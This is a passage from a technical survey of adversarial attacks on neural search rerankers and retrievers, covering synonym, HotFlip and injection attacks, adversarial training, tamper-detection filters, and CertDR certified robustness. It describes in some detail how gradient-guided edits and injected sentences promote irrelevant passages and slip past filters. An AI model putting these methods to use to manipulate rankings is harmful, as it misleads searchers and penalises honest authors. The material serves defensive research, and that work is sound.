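Without any defence, the reranker learns from sets of one query, one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones, and its loss falls as the relevant passage outscores the rest. Most of the defences add a penalty to this loss. If $d'$ is a manipulated version of passage $d$, the penalty is

$$w\,\max\bigl(0,\ f(q,d')-f(q,d)\bigr)^2.$$

An edit that raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5 incurs a penalty of $0.25w$, where $w$ sets the strength of the training, and an edit that lowers the score incurs none. PIAT also penalizes score drops. The one-sided penalty suits promotion attacks, which aim to raise a page's score, but it allows the model to lower the score of any text that looks damaged, including an honest page full of typing errors.

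Rudimentary training applies this penalty to crude edits that insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap whole words. Each training passage gets one edit, which takes almost no computation to make.

HotFlip training replaces a token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that seems likely to raise the score most. The original *HotFlip* (2017) attacked classifiers that read text character by character. Running the model on every possible replacement at every position would take far too long, so the method estimates the effect of each swap from the gradient. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$, $e_a$ the vector of the token there now, and $e_b$ the vector of a candidate. Then

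$$f(q,d_{a\to b})-f(q,d)\ \approx\ (e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i .$$

*White-to-Black* (2019) explains that one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate the best swap. For example, with a gradient of $(2,-1)$, replacing a token whose vector is $(0.1, 0.3)$ with one at $(0.4, 0.2)$ should raise the score by $2\times0.3+(-1)\times(-0.1)=0.7$. The estimate assumes the score changes linearly, so it can be badly wrong when the two vectors are far apart. It also ignores meaning, and the resulting text is mostly nonsense.

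Injection training adds text to passages instead of changing their words. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested such additions as attacks. When they added a random sentence to the end of the passage that a MiniLM cross-encoder scored highest, the passage still ranked in the top five 92.6% of the time. When they pasted the query at the start of random passages, 13.0% of them ranked first. Larger rerankers were not consistently more robust. The 2026 study uses the penalty above to train against sentence injection. For query injection, the penalty applies when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores the relevant passage.

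Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a small vector to the embedding of every token, including the query's, instead of changing the text. The shifted input starts at a random point within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, takes one gradient step in the direction that increases the ranking loss, and is moved back to the boundary if it is farther than $\epsilon$ away. Here $\epsilon$ is a distance between vectors, not the substitution budget discussed earlier. The model trains on the clean and shifted inputs together, and a larger $\epsilon$ means stronger training.

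The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler relative of PGD, takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. In 2023 Lupart and Clinchant trained first-stage retrievers with it and got better rankings on familiar and new collections, and for queries with typing errors. Tamber and colleagues note that the aim was better ranking rather than resistance to attackers.

The last method is paraphrasing. A language model rewrites each passage, and the penalty is the squared difference between the scores of the original and the rewrite. Of the five methods, this looks most like PIAT, because it trains the reranker to give the same score when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

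### Which training stops which attack

Tamber and colleagues tested the rerankers on the 2019 and 2020 TREC DL queries, with 100 candidate passages per query. For each query, they took three irrelevant passages and tried to move each one to first place by editing it. The attack ran for at most 512 steps. At each step, it scored up to 256 edited versions and kept the best 16 to edit further. The edits were rudimentary changes, HotFlip swaps, or swaps proposed by a masked language model (MLM), which hides a word and suggests others that fit the context.

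Query injection also had to reach first place to count as a success. Sentence injection succeeded if the unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score at all. The table gives success rates at medium training strength, with the average number of edits in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 edits.

| Reranker trained on | Rudimentary attack | HotFlip attack | MLM attack | Sentence injection | Query injection |
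|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Rudimentary edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injection | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% | 2.57% |
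| First four combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

The editing attacks have high success rates everywhere because the attacker can make as many edits as they like, so the number of edits is more informative. Training on either rudimentary edits or HotFlip swaps makes all three editing attacks harder, so some protection carries over from one kind of edit to another. Neither helps against injection. Training on injection almost eliminates successful injections but leaves the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits.

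Even among editing attacks, adversarial training protects less against those that differ more from the attacks used in training. At the strongest setting, training on rudimentary attacks cut their success rate from 94.2% to 30.2%. Against the same model, 88.7% of MLM attacks still succeeded, although they needed 138 edits instead of 88. Testing that reranker only on the manipulation it was trained on would have made it look far safer than it was, and PIAT's main result comes from this kind of test.

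MLM swaps are the closest thing in the study to a synonym attack, but the resemblance is loose because a word that fits the context need not mean the same as the one it replaces. In one example, the query asks whether caffeine is a narcotic and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 128 MLM swaps, the passage ranks first, but it also ends with garbled sentences about coffee poisoning, so a reranker that now finds it more relevant to caffeine is not obviously making a mistake. Tamber and colleagues list PRADA's synonyms among the attacks they did not test, so we can only guess whether the training would help against PRADA. Training on edits seems likely to help modestly, and training on injections seems likely not to help.

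The results also bear on the control missing from the PIAT experiments, a consistency penalty with random synonyms. Rudimentary training shows that a penalty combined with edits that take little compute can give real protection without running an attack on every training passage. Paraphrase training rewards stable scores when the wording changes, but it made none of the editing attacks harder, perhaps because fluent rewrites contain too few of the odd changes that attackers exploit. Random synonym swaps fall somewhere between these two kinds of edit, and it would be worth testing how much protection they give.

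An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues ran two attacks on a retriever with strong rudimentary training. A search with 64 versions per step and at most 128 steps succeeded 9.3% of the time, against 72.2% for the retriever without that training. The full search, with 256 versions and 512 steps, succeeded 78.0% of the time, against 99.7%. PRADA searches far less than either, so PIAT's 36.1% may be partly due to a short search, although more searching might help PRADA much less because it is limited to a synonym list.

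Which protections carry over also depends on the model. Injection training helped the reward model against edits, raising the average number of rudimentary edits from 98 to 163, but slightly weakened the reranker. Retrievers were the hardest to protect. HotFlip attacks on them succeeded every time at every training setting, and training raised the average number of swaps from 16 to about 24 at most. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) also describes a small effect in an earlier experiment, where fine-tuning a retriever with 7,000 adversarial passages as negative examples lowered attack success by a relative 7.9%.

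### Why small shifts in embedding space are not synonym swaps

PGD training barely changed the MLM attack's edit count, which rose from 88 to 91. The training had seemed likely to cover synonyms, because they tend to have similar vectors and PGD trains on nearby vectors.

A word swap moves a word's vector all the way to another word's vector. Suppose "good" sits at $(0,0)$, its synonym "great" at $(0.9,0)$ and its antonym "bad" at $(0,0.5)$. A ball of radius 0.3 around "good" contains neither of the other words, so a model can be stable inside it and still react strongly to "great". Any ball around "good" that is large enough to contain "great" also contains "bad", which a ranker should be free to react to. Almost every other point in such a ball corresponds to no word.

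This arrangement is common in real embeddings, so PRADA and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) both take their synonyms from specially adjusted word vectors. A reranker's own embeddings have not been adjusted this way.

At the strongest reranker setting, $\epsilon$ is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.008, which is probably much less than the distance between the vectors of any two ordinary words. The training flattens the score immediately around each word, but not necessarily as far as the next word. PGD also moves every token slightly, while a synonym attack moves a few words a long way and leaves most unchanged.

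Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, compared training on a ball around the embeddings with training on HotFlip-style word swaps, using classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Both methods gave some protection against synonym swaps found by a genetic search, but training on word swaps gave much more. An LSTM, an older type of text network, classified 1.0% of attacked reviews correctly after standard training, 20.1% after training on the ball, and 72.5% after training on word swaps. For a second network design, the figures were 7.0%, 36.7% and 51.2%.

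Their own method kept the convenience of continuous shifts and changed the region. For a word with permitted synonyms $s_1,\dots,s_T$ (including itself) and vectors $v(s_j)$, it trains on points of the form

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j\,v(s_j), \qquad a_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j=1.$$

This is the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In the toy example, the hull of "good" and "great" is the line between them, and "bad" is not on it. An extra term pushes the mixture towards a single real synonym. Accuracy under attack reached 79.0% for the LSTM and 78.2% for the other network. Unfortunately, the 2026 comparison has no method of this sort, though it seems the most natural way to adapt PGD to synonym attacks on rerankers.

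### Clean effectiveness across twelve collections

Tamber and colleagues also ran every model on unaltered documents from the two TREC DL sets and ten BEIR collections. The reranker scores below are nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Where a cell has three figures, they are for weak, medium and strong training.

| Reranker trained on | TREC DL 2019 | TREC DL 2020 | Mean of ten BEIR collections |
|---|---|---|---|
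| Nothing extra | 78.6 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| Rudimentary edits | 77.7 / 77.2 / 77.0 | 76.9 / 76.9 / 76.4 | 58.7 / 59.1 / 58.8 |
| HotFlip swaps | 76.8 / 77.4 / 76.8 | 76.5 / 76.1 / 76.8 | 58.5 / 58.4 / 58.7 |
| PGD | 78.0 / 78.4 / 78.5 | 77.0 / 78.3 / 78.9 | 58.4 / 59.0 / 59.6 |
| Injection | 75.6 / 77.6 / 75.9 | 74.5 / 76.4 / 73.0 | 58.7 / 58.9 / 58.8 |
| First four combined (medium) | 78.1 | 77.8 | 59.3 |

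Across all twelve collections, the reranker without adversarial training averages 61.5, and no adversarially trained one falls below 61.4. Adversarial training therefore appears to do almost no harm to average effectiveness, and Tamber and colleagues describe the methods as often improving both effectiveness and robustness. However, every model trained on rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps or injections scored below the original reranker on both TREC DL sets, which consist of web searches over MS MARCO passages and are the closest setting to a search engine.

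With strong injection training, the average hides losses on individual collections. The training took 2.7 points off TREC DL 2019 and 4.2 off TREC DL 2020, but added 3.0 on Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about the climate to check against Wikipedia. Smaller gains elsewhere kept the drop in the average to 0.1. The TREC DL sets are small, and all these comparisons use the same untrained model, so some of the gap could come from that model scoring well by chance. A web search company would still want to rule out a loss of that size before deploying the model.

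The retrievers are a more extreme case. Their average score is 57.0 without adversarial training, 56.3 at the strongest HotFlip setting and 57.3 at the strongest PGD setting. The 0.3-point improvement with PGD combines gains totalling 19.6 points on eight collections with losses totalling 16.1 points on the other four, averaged over all twelve. The largest loss was on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, where the score fell from 51.6 to 42.5. The PGD retriever also lost 3.6 points on SciFact, which consists of scientific claims, and 2.1 on the financial questions of FiQA.

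This kind of average weights every collection equally, but no search engine's queries are divided that way. If half of an engine's queries resembled Natural Questions and the rest were spread evenly over the other eleven collections, the strongest PGD setting would lower its average score by about 4 points.

For rerankers, PGD looks much safer. The strongest setting improved results on ten of the twelve collections, including Natural Questions, and lost at most 0.4 points on the other two. Of the single methods, PGD is the best for clean effectiveness but one of the weaker ones for robustness.

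FiQA's documents are informal and written by ordinary users, so they provide a rough check on whether adversarial training penalizes honest but untidy writing. The reranker scored 44.2 on FiQA without adversarial training, and 44.6, 44.5 and 43.9 as rudimentary training grew stronger. If the penalty taught the model to mark down untidy text, the effect on FiQA was slight.

### What combining the methods gained and cost

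The combined model trains on rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps, PGD and injections together. Its main advantage is breadth, since it is about as hard to attack with rudimentary edits as the model trained only on those, and almost as resistant to injection as the injection model. Its average clean score is 62.4, nearly a point above the reranker without adversarial training. Training on HotFlip alone protects better against HotFlip attacks, which needed 178 swaps against that model and 151 against the combined one. Against MLM swaps, the attack most like synonym substitution, adding the other three kinds of training to rudimentary edits gained almost nothing, since the attack needed 116 edits against the combined model and 115 against the model trained only on rudimentary edits.

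For large language models, too, *MixAT* (2025) reports that adversarial training combining shifts in embedding space with changes to the text protected against a wider range of attacks than training with either alone. Tamber and colleagues add that adversarial training often made those models less useful, whereas the rerankers' average performance did not fall.

Training the combined reranker took about 40 hours on four H100 GPUs, or 160 GPU-hours, and the smaller retriever took about 20. There is no matching figure for ordinary training, but by a rough count each training step needs four or five forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one, because PGD and HotFlip each require a gradient before the model can learn from the result. To limit the extra computation, training applied only one of the three text manipulations, chosen at random, to each passage. As with PIAT, the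 finished reranker is no slower to run.

Even the combined training leaves out documents that a language model writes from scratch to rank well. In *VerTox*, one such document per query, written by the best of three generators, ranked first for 68% of queries on average against RankLLaMA, a large cross-encoder. HotFlip documents almost never ranked first in the same test. The generated text is fluent, and the generator is trained not to copy the query, so the text has none of the damaged words, stray sentences or pasted queries that the combined reranker learned to discount. The experiments include no adversarially trained reranker, so it is unknown whether any of this training would help against such documents.

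## Filtering out documents that look altered

A search company can put a filter in front of the reranker instead of retraining it. The filter, or detector, scores each retrieved document for signs of tampering, and the search engine discards documents whose scores cross a threshold. This works with any reranker, but a false alarm removes an unaltered page from the results altogether, whereas a badly trained reranker might only move it down a few places.

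*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for filters that remove documents that look altered. This benchmark is still the main evidence on how well these filters work against synonym swaps.

### The benchmark

The benchmark pairs MS MARCO passages with altered versions made by three attacks on a MiniLM cross-encoder. PRADA swaps words for synonyms. PAT starts the passage with a few trigger words chosen to raise its score while keeping the text fairly fluent. IDEM, from the same group's *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations*, uses the language model BART to write sentences linking the query to the passage, then inserts one that raises the score and fits the surrounding text.

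For each query and each attack, Chen and colleagues picked a random passage ranked between 51 and 1,000, attacked it, and kept the result only if the attack raised its rank. This gave 143,897 pairs for training, 10,079 for validation and 10,065 for testing, with roughly a third of each set from PRADA. The dataset therefore doesn't measure how well detectors catch edits that fail to raise a passage's rank.

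Many of the PRADA successes are probably small. Chen and colleagues warn that some altered passages, most likely PRADA's, may fail to rise on other hardware because the gains in score can be tiny. *Led to Mislead* reports a PRADA attack on the same MiniLM reranker in which only 1.2% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 reached the top ten. That attack also changed about 13 tokens per passage, far more than the four or five words in the original PRADA experiments. If the benchmark's passages were changed as much, they were easier to detect than passages with fewer substitutions would have been.

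### How the detectors work

The oldest detector is a spamicity score called OSD, for online spam detection. It uses TF-IDF, a word weighting similar to BM25's, so a page stuffed with keywords gets a high score. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* notes that the method often misclassifies pages and can only catch changes that add query terms. It can therefore miss synonym attacks, which need not add any.

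The perplexity detector measures how predictable a text is to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 44 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely words. An awkward synonym has a low probability and so raises the perplexity.

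Perplexity averages over all the words in a passage, so a single swap has little effect on it. Suppose a 58-word passage contains one swap that makes a word 100 times less likely, and the other probabilities stay the same. The perplexity rises by a factor of $100^{1/58}$, or about 1.08. Thirteen such swaps raise it by a factor of 2.8. Unaltered passages also vary in perplexity. In *Led to Mislead*, those from the middle of the ranking had an average perplexity of 37.3, while those at the very bottom averaged 51.4, which is 1.38 times as high. A perplexity filter therefore has some chance of catching 13 swaps but hardly any of catching one. Attackers can succeed with very few swaps. The single-word attacks of Karmakar and colleagues succeeded up to 91% of the time while changing fewer than two tokens per document on average.

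The acceptability detector is a RoBERTa model (a retrained version of BERT) trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability to tell well-formed sentences from faulty ones. It discards passages that score below a threshold. Like spamicity and perplexity, it is not trained on attacks, and the benchmark's training pairs are used only to set its threshold.

The last detectors are BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the pairs, with each passage labeled "original" or "altered". Chen and colleagues trained two versions of each, one given only the passage and one also given the query.

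### Attacks the detector has and hasn't seen

The first test uses equal numbers of original and altered passages, so random guessing would be right half the time. For the results in the table, Chen and colleagues set the thresholds and trained the classifiers using only PRADA pairs. Each entry gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of altered passages detected. The last column shows results on the PRADA test pairs.

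| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 50.0% (0.8%) | 50.4% (1.6%) | 51.6% (3.9%) | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 76.0% (69.8%) | 57.7% (31.5%) | 50.4% (17.2%) | 17.9% |
| Acceptability | 81.1% (83.2%) | 80.5% (82.1%) | 58.1% (38.8%) | 21.0% |
| BERT, passage only | 95.0% (92.0%) | 54.3% (10.8%) | 51.8% (6.1%) | 2.1% |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 99.8% (99.8%) | 50.1% (0.4%) | 49.9% (0.0%) | 0.1% |

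A RoBERTa classifier trained on PRADA is almost perfect at detecting that attack but fails on PAT and IDEM. Its accuracy on those two is about 50% because it labels nearly every passage as original, and it misses every IDEM passage in the test. Classifiers trained on the other attacks also do poorly on PRADA. The one trained on PAT catches 11.6% of PRADA passages, and the one trained on IDEM catches 2.2%.

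Spamicity cannot detect synonym swaps at any useful threshold. At the threshold that suits PAT, it flags 39% of the originals and 35% of their PRADA versions, so the attack makes passages look slightly less like spam. This may be because swapping a repeated word for a synonym reduces repetition.

The acceptability detector carries over best from one attack to another, scoring about the same on PAT as on PRADA. Both attacks leave faulty grammar, which a model that has learned grammar in general can spot. IDEM's sentences are more fluent, so most of them pass. The detector also flags about a fifth of unaltered passages, because web pages are full of fragments, lists and clumsy sentences, and many people write in a second language.

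Training on all three attacks at once solves the problem for those three, with RoBERTa reaching 99.0% on PRADA and 98.0% overall. But the share of honest passages it flags in the PRADA test pairs rises from 0.1% to 1.7%. Covering more attacks may raise this share further, because the detector has to flag more kinds of writing.

An accuracy of 99.8% is surprisingly high for recognising synonym swaps, many of which are harmless word choices. The classifier may have learned to detect a by-product of the attack program. PRADA edits word pieces, and turning those back into text could change spacing or capital letters, which a classifier would learn quickly. The experiments do not rule this out, and an attacker could remove such a clue by tidying the text. The transfer results show that a PRADA-trained detector misses inserted text. Because PRADA is the only synonym attack in the benchmark, they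 do not show whether the detector would recognise synonyms chosen by a different method, which matters more for defending against word substitution.

### What filtering does to a ranking

In the second test, Chen and colleagues took BM25's top 1,000 passages for each query, replaced up to three of them with altered versions, removed any the detector flagged, and reranked the rest. They had set thresholds and trained classifiers on all three attacks. The classifiers in the table discard a passage only if they give it at least a 99% probability of being altered.

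| Filter | MRR@10 | Altered passages caught | Honest passages flagged | Relevant passages lost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no attack | 0.3919 | – | – | – |
| No filter, under attack | 0.3599 | – | – | – |
| Spamicity | 0.1215 | 46.9% | 30.3% | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.2734 | 49.3% | 26.2% | 0.31 |
| Acceptability | 0.3040 | 72.4% | 26.4% | 0.26 |
| BERT, passage only | 0.3856 | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.02 |
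| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.3852 | 96.8% | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| BERT, with query | 0.3345 | 94.0% | 1.0% | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.3561 | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.10 |

The attack lowers MRR@10 by 0.032, and the passage-only RoBERTa filter recovers about four fifths of that loss. The three filters that were not trained on attacks each reduce MRR@10 by more than the attack does. The perplexity filter lowers it by a further 0.087 because it removes the relevant passage for nearly a third of queries.

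Chen and colleagues also chose new thresholds for these three to maximize MRR@10. The best thresholds in effect switched them off. The perplexity threshold rose from 44 to 472, at which the filter catches 1.2% of altered passages and MRR@10 stays at 0.3599. According to *VerTox*, word substitution can leave documents vulnerable to simple perplexity filtering. On this benchmark, altered passages do have higher perplexity on average, but no threshold made the filter worth using.

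BERT's MRR@10 is slightly higher than RoBERTa's, although BERT catches fewer altered passages and flags nearly twice as many unaltered ones. False alarms can raise MRR@10, because deleting an unaltered passage ranked above the labelled one moves the labelled passage up. BERT deleted 0.30 such passages per query and RoBERTa 0.17. The labelled passage is not always the best answer, so some of the deleted passages may have been better. The tiny difference in MRR@10 is therefore no reason to prefer BERT.

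### Why a detector that sees the query discards relevant passages

Adding the query raises RoBERTa's accuracy on the balanced test from 98.0% to 99.4%, but makes it worse than no filter in the ranking test. The detector flags fewer unaltered passages in total, but the particular ones it flags hurt the ranking.

The cause lies in the training pairs. The originals come from rank 51 or below, so few of them answer the query well, and their altered versions all score higher for it. A classifier given both texts can therefore learn that a passage matching the query closely is probably altered. It then tends to also flag passages that match the query because they answer it. Chen and colleagues describe such a detector as behaving more like a relevance model.

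The flagging rates fit this explanation. When given the query, RoBERTa flags 0.5% of honest passages, about five per list, and these include an average of 0.10 relevant passages per query. Nearly every query has just one relevant passage, so that passage is about 20 times as likely to be flagged as an honest passage in general. Without the query, RoBERTa flags 1.2% of honest passages and about 2% of relevant ones, so relevant passages are less than twice as likely to be flagged.

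The spamicity filter probably has the same fault for a simpler reason. A passage that answers a question tends to repeat its important words, and repeated rare words raise the spamicity score.

The benchmark does not test an obvious remedy, which is to add relevant passages to the training data with the label "original". MS MARCO can supply plenty of examples because its training queries come with labelled relevant passages. The classifier could then no longer use a close match with the query as a sign of tampering, and the query might help it detect sentences that serve only to raise the passage's ranking.

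### Sixteen honest passages for every three altered ones

In the balanced test, half of the passages are altered. In a list of 1,000 candidates, at most three are, and this changes what a flag means. Take the passage-only RoBERTa at its standard threshold of 50%, where it catches 97.7% of altered passages and flags 1.6% of honest ones. With three altered passages in the list, the share of flagged passages that really are altered is

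$$\frac{0.977\times 3}{0.977\times 3 + 0.016\times 997} \approx \frac{2.9}{2.9+16.0} \approx 0.16.$$

The filter removes about 16 unaltered passages to catch about three altered ones. On the balanced test, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make more than 98% of flags correct. In the list of 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3% for half of the flags to be correct.

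Most lists on a real search engine would contain no altered passages. If one query in 100 had three in its list, the filter would remove about 1,600 unaltered passages for every three altered ones it caught. The perplexity filter would remove about 260 unaltered passages from every list.

Searchers would hardly notice most of these losses, because few people look as far as rank 400. At this threshold, on average only 0.25 of the 16 honest passages lost rank above the relevant one. The losses matter more to the passages' authors, because a passage-only detector ignores the query, so a false alarm hides a passage from every search. Applied to all 8.84 million MS MARCO passages, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% would hide about 140,000 of them, though the rate might differ for passages that BM25 rarely retrieves.

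Because the verdict is fixed, a search engine can run the detector once when it indexes a page instead of at every query. It could also rerank first and check only the top ten results. At the same false-alarm rate, this would remove about 0.16 honest passages per query instead of 16 and protect the first page almost as well. Chen and colleagues filtered before reranking and did not test this order.

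### The cost when nobody is attacking

Chen and colleagues did not run the filters on lists without altered passages, but their other results allow an estimate of MRR@10 on such lists. At the 99% threshold, RoBERTa removes 96.8% of the altered passages, which leaves almost the same list as if there had been no attack. If the passages it misses account for 3.2% of the attack's damage, they lower MRR@10 by about 0.001. The filtered score on clean lists would then be about 0.386, roughly 0.006 below the unfiltered score.

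Counting lost passages gives a similar figure. Losing the relevant passage for 2% of queries should lower the score by about $0.02 \times 0.39$, or 0.008, though deleting honest passages ranked above the relevant one offsets a little of that loss.

So the filter gains 0.025 on lists with three altered passages and loses about 0.006 on clean ones. It raises the average only if nearly a fifth of queries are attacked on that scale, which is unlikely for most search engines. PIAT recovered a similar share of the damage in its own experiments, about 83%, with no loss on clean lists. A filter with this false-alarm rate therefore does not look like the better choice for synonym attacks, although the two results come from different rerankers and different numbers of altered passages. Checking only the top ten passages would not help much, because MRR@10 depends on those passages.

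### Newer detectors

Research on detecting synonym swaps has advanced little since this benchmark. The journal version of the survey, Liu (2025), gives Chen and colleagues' classifiers as its only example of learned detection for rankers, and lists defence against unseen attacks among the open problems. Two studies from 2026 test newer filters, mainly for language models that rank products. Neither includes a synonym-swapping attack, but their findings on false alarms and thresholds are still useful.

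*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of editing a product description to make it rank higher. Some add text at the end and others rewrite the whole description. The filters for detecting these edits were a list of promotional words and phrases, a perplexity measure, and a language model asked whether the text tries to influence a ranking. The word list flagged 6% of untouched descriptions, so Nimase and colleagues set the language model to the same false-alarm rate.

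Perplexity exposed only the garbled endings that gradient-based searches produced. The other main methods made the text more predictable than the original, so a perplexity filter would let them through. The judge caught all or most edits of some types but few of others. When the study scored the edits with the BGE cross-encoder, the most effective was a summary placed before the description. It raised products by an average of 29% of the maximum possible rise in rank, and the judge flagged only 18% of these summaries.

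Nimase and colleagues also measured how much of the ranking gain remained after filtering, which can be hard to predict from the detection rate. The judge flagged 31% of the rewrites that combined several styles, yet 86% of their average gain on the main language-model ranker remained, because most of the flagged rewrites had not promoted the product.

A threshold's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the collection. One threshold flagged 5% of unaltered documents in four collections but 43% of unaltered descriptions in a fifth. All the thresholds in the 2023 benchmark come from MS MARCO, so a company would need to set its own using its own pages.

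*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2026) uses a language model to rate each text on five persuasion devices, such as stacked endorsements and attacks on named rivals, and moves the text to the bottom of the list if any one device is strong enough. It caught 89.6% of attacks that add a step-by-step argument for the product and 96.2% of those that add fake reviews, with false alarms on 1.2% of honest texts. On MS MARCO passages alone, it caught only 50% and 77% respectively, since an argument for a web page sounds less like a sales pitch than one for a product.

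Yu and colleagues measured the harm to honest sellers more directly than the 2023 benchmark did. In a test on 120 queries, their filter pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the top three. Paraphrasing every candidate before ranking pushed out 4.0%, and cutting every description to 500 characters pushed out 4.5%. Both alternatives blocked about as many attacks as the filter.

Their system also has a perplexity check, which addresses the averaging problem by splitting the text into windows of ten tokens and using the highest window perplexity. A swap that makes one word 100 times less likely then raises its window's perplexity by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.08 for a whole passage. But legitimate product listings also contain some very unpredictable windows, perhaps because of model numbers and specifications, so Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 20,000 to keep false alarms low.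 A single odd synonym would rarely lift an ordinary window that far. On a second collection of products, the threshold for 1% false alarms was about 8,757, and with the 20,000 threshold the check caught 22% of the optimised prompts.

The rewrites in the study that most resemble synonym swapping change a listing's style, for example by using rarer words or more technical terms. Yu and colleagues classed these as legitimate before running the tests, and the system flagged between 1.3% and 2.1% of them, close to its rate for untouched text. Treating such rewrites as legitimate seems reasonable, since writers choose between synonyms all the time, but it also means that a detector of this type would probably miss a fluent synonym attack. A filter can catch such an attack only by the mistakes it leaves in the text, and a more careful attacker will leave fewer.

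## Proving that no synonym swap can reach the top K (CertDR)

A careful attacker may get past any filter, and testing cannot show that a retrained reranker will withstand every permitted edit. Wu and colleagues' 2022 paper on certified robustness proposed CertDR, which can sometimes prove that no permitted edit will succeed. CertDR ranks each document by the average score of many copies with randomly swapped words. Permitted edits to the document can change this average only by a limited amount, which the defender can calculate in advance. If the document in tenth place leads every lower document by more than this limit, no permitted edit can lift a lower document into the top ten.

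### What the certificate guarantees

In symbols, certified top-$K$ robustness on one query's list requires a proof that

$$\operatorname{rank}(d')>K\quad\text{for every } d \text{ below rank } K \text{ and every } d'\in\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon),$$

where $\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)$ is again the set of permitted versions of $d$. Wu and colleagues set the budget to 1, so the attacker may replace every word. A proof for that budget also covers attackers who replace fewer words.

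The guarantee still holds if many writers attack at once. Editing one document does not change the scores of the others, so if no single document from outside the top $K$ can be edited to pass the one at rank $K$, editing many of them together won't get any of them past it either.

The certificate does not cover moves within the top $K$. With $K=10$, swapping synonyms may still move the tenth result to first place, where it would get about 16 times as many clicks by the click rates that Wu and colleagues quote. A separate certificate for $K=1$ would rule this out. Wu and colleagues leave a guarantee on the order within the top $K$ to future work.

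The definition also doesn't require the ranking to be good. CertDR builds on a certificate for text classifiers from *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which counts a text as certified only if the classifier also labels it correctly. The ranking version has no such condition, so a reranker that ignored the documents' text would be certified on every list.

Scoring every permitted version of every lower-ranked document is infeasible, especially when the attacker may replace every word. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the permitted versions of real film reviews. The median was $10^{31}$ per review and the largest was $10^{271}$.

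Jia and colleagues avoided this count by calculating limits inside the network. For each position in the text, they took the smallest box containing the vectors of all permitted words. They then calculated upper and lower limits on every value in the network, layer by layer. The final limits hold for every version of the text, but they can be much wider than the true range. According to Ye and colleagues, the method also needs whole words as input, which excludes models such as BERT that split words into pieces.

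### Averaging over random swaps

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's output with its average over many randomly altered copies of the input. The name comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which applied the method to image classifiers by adding random noise to an image many times, classifying each noisy copy and returning the most common answer. If an attacker changes the image slightly, most of its noisy copies still look like noisy copies of the original, so the vote can shift only a little. This holds for a network of any size or design because the method doesn't look inside the network. Ye and colleagues adapted the idea to text by swapping words at random, and Wu and colleagues extended it from classification to ranking.

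CertDR uses two sets for each word $w$. The synonym set $S_w$ contains the words that the attacker may put in its place. The perturbation set $T_w$ contains the words from which the defender draws at random. Both include $w$ itself. To make a random copy $R$ of a document, the defender replaces each word independently with a member of its perturbation set, giving every member the same chance. The smoothed score is the average over all such copies:

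$$\bar f(q,d)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\,[\,f(q,R)\,].$$

The original score $f$ has to lie between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid can ensure. The search engine also has to rank by $\bar f$, because the certificate applies only to the smoothed ranker.

Suppose a document has one replaceable word, "cheap", whose perturbation set contains ten words. The smoothed score is the average score of ten copies of the document, one for each word. If those scores add up to 4, the smoothed score is 0.40. Now an attacker replaces "cheap" with "economical", whose perturbation set also has ten words, nine of them the same. Nine of the ten copies therefore stay the same, and one is replaced. At worst, the old copy scored 0 and the new one scores 1, so the total rises from 4 to 5 and the smoothed score from 0.40 to 0.50. This limit holds however the reranker scores the new copy, and the defender never has to score the attacked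 document.

### The limit on an attacked document's score

Theorem 4.1 in Wu and colleagues' paper extends this example to documents of any length. Define the overlap of a word as the smallest share of its perturbation set that it has in common with any of its permitted synonyms:

$$o_w=\min_{w'\in S_w}\frac{|T_w\cap T_{w'}|}{|T_w|}.$$

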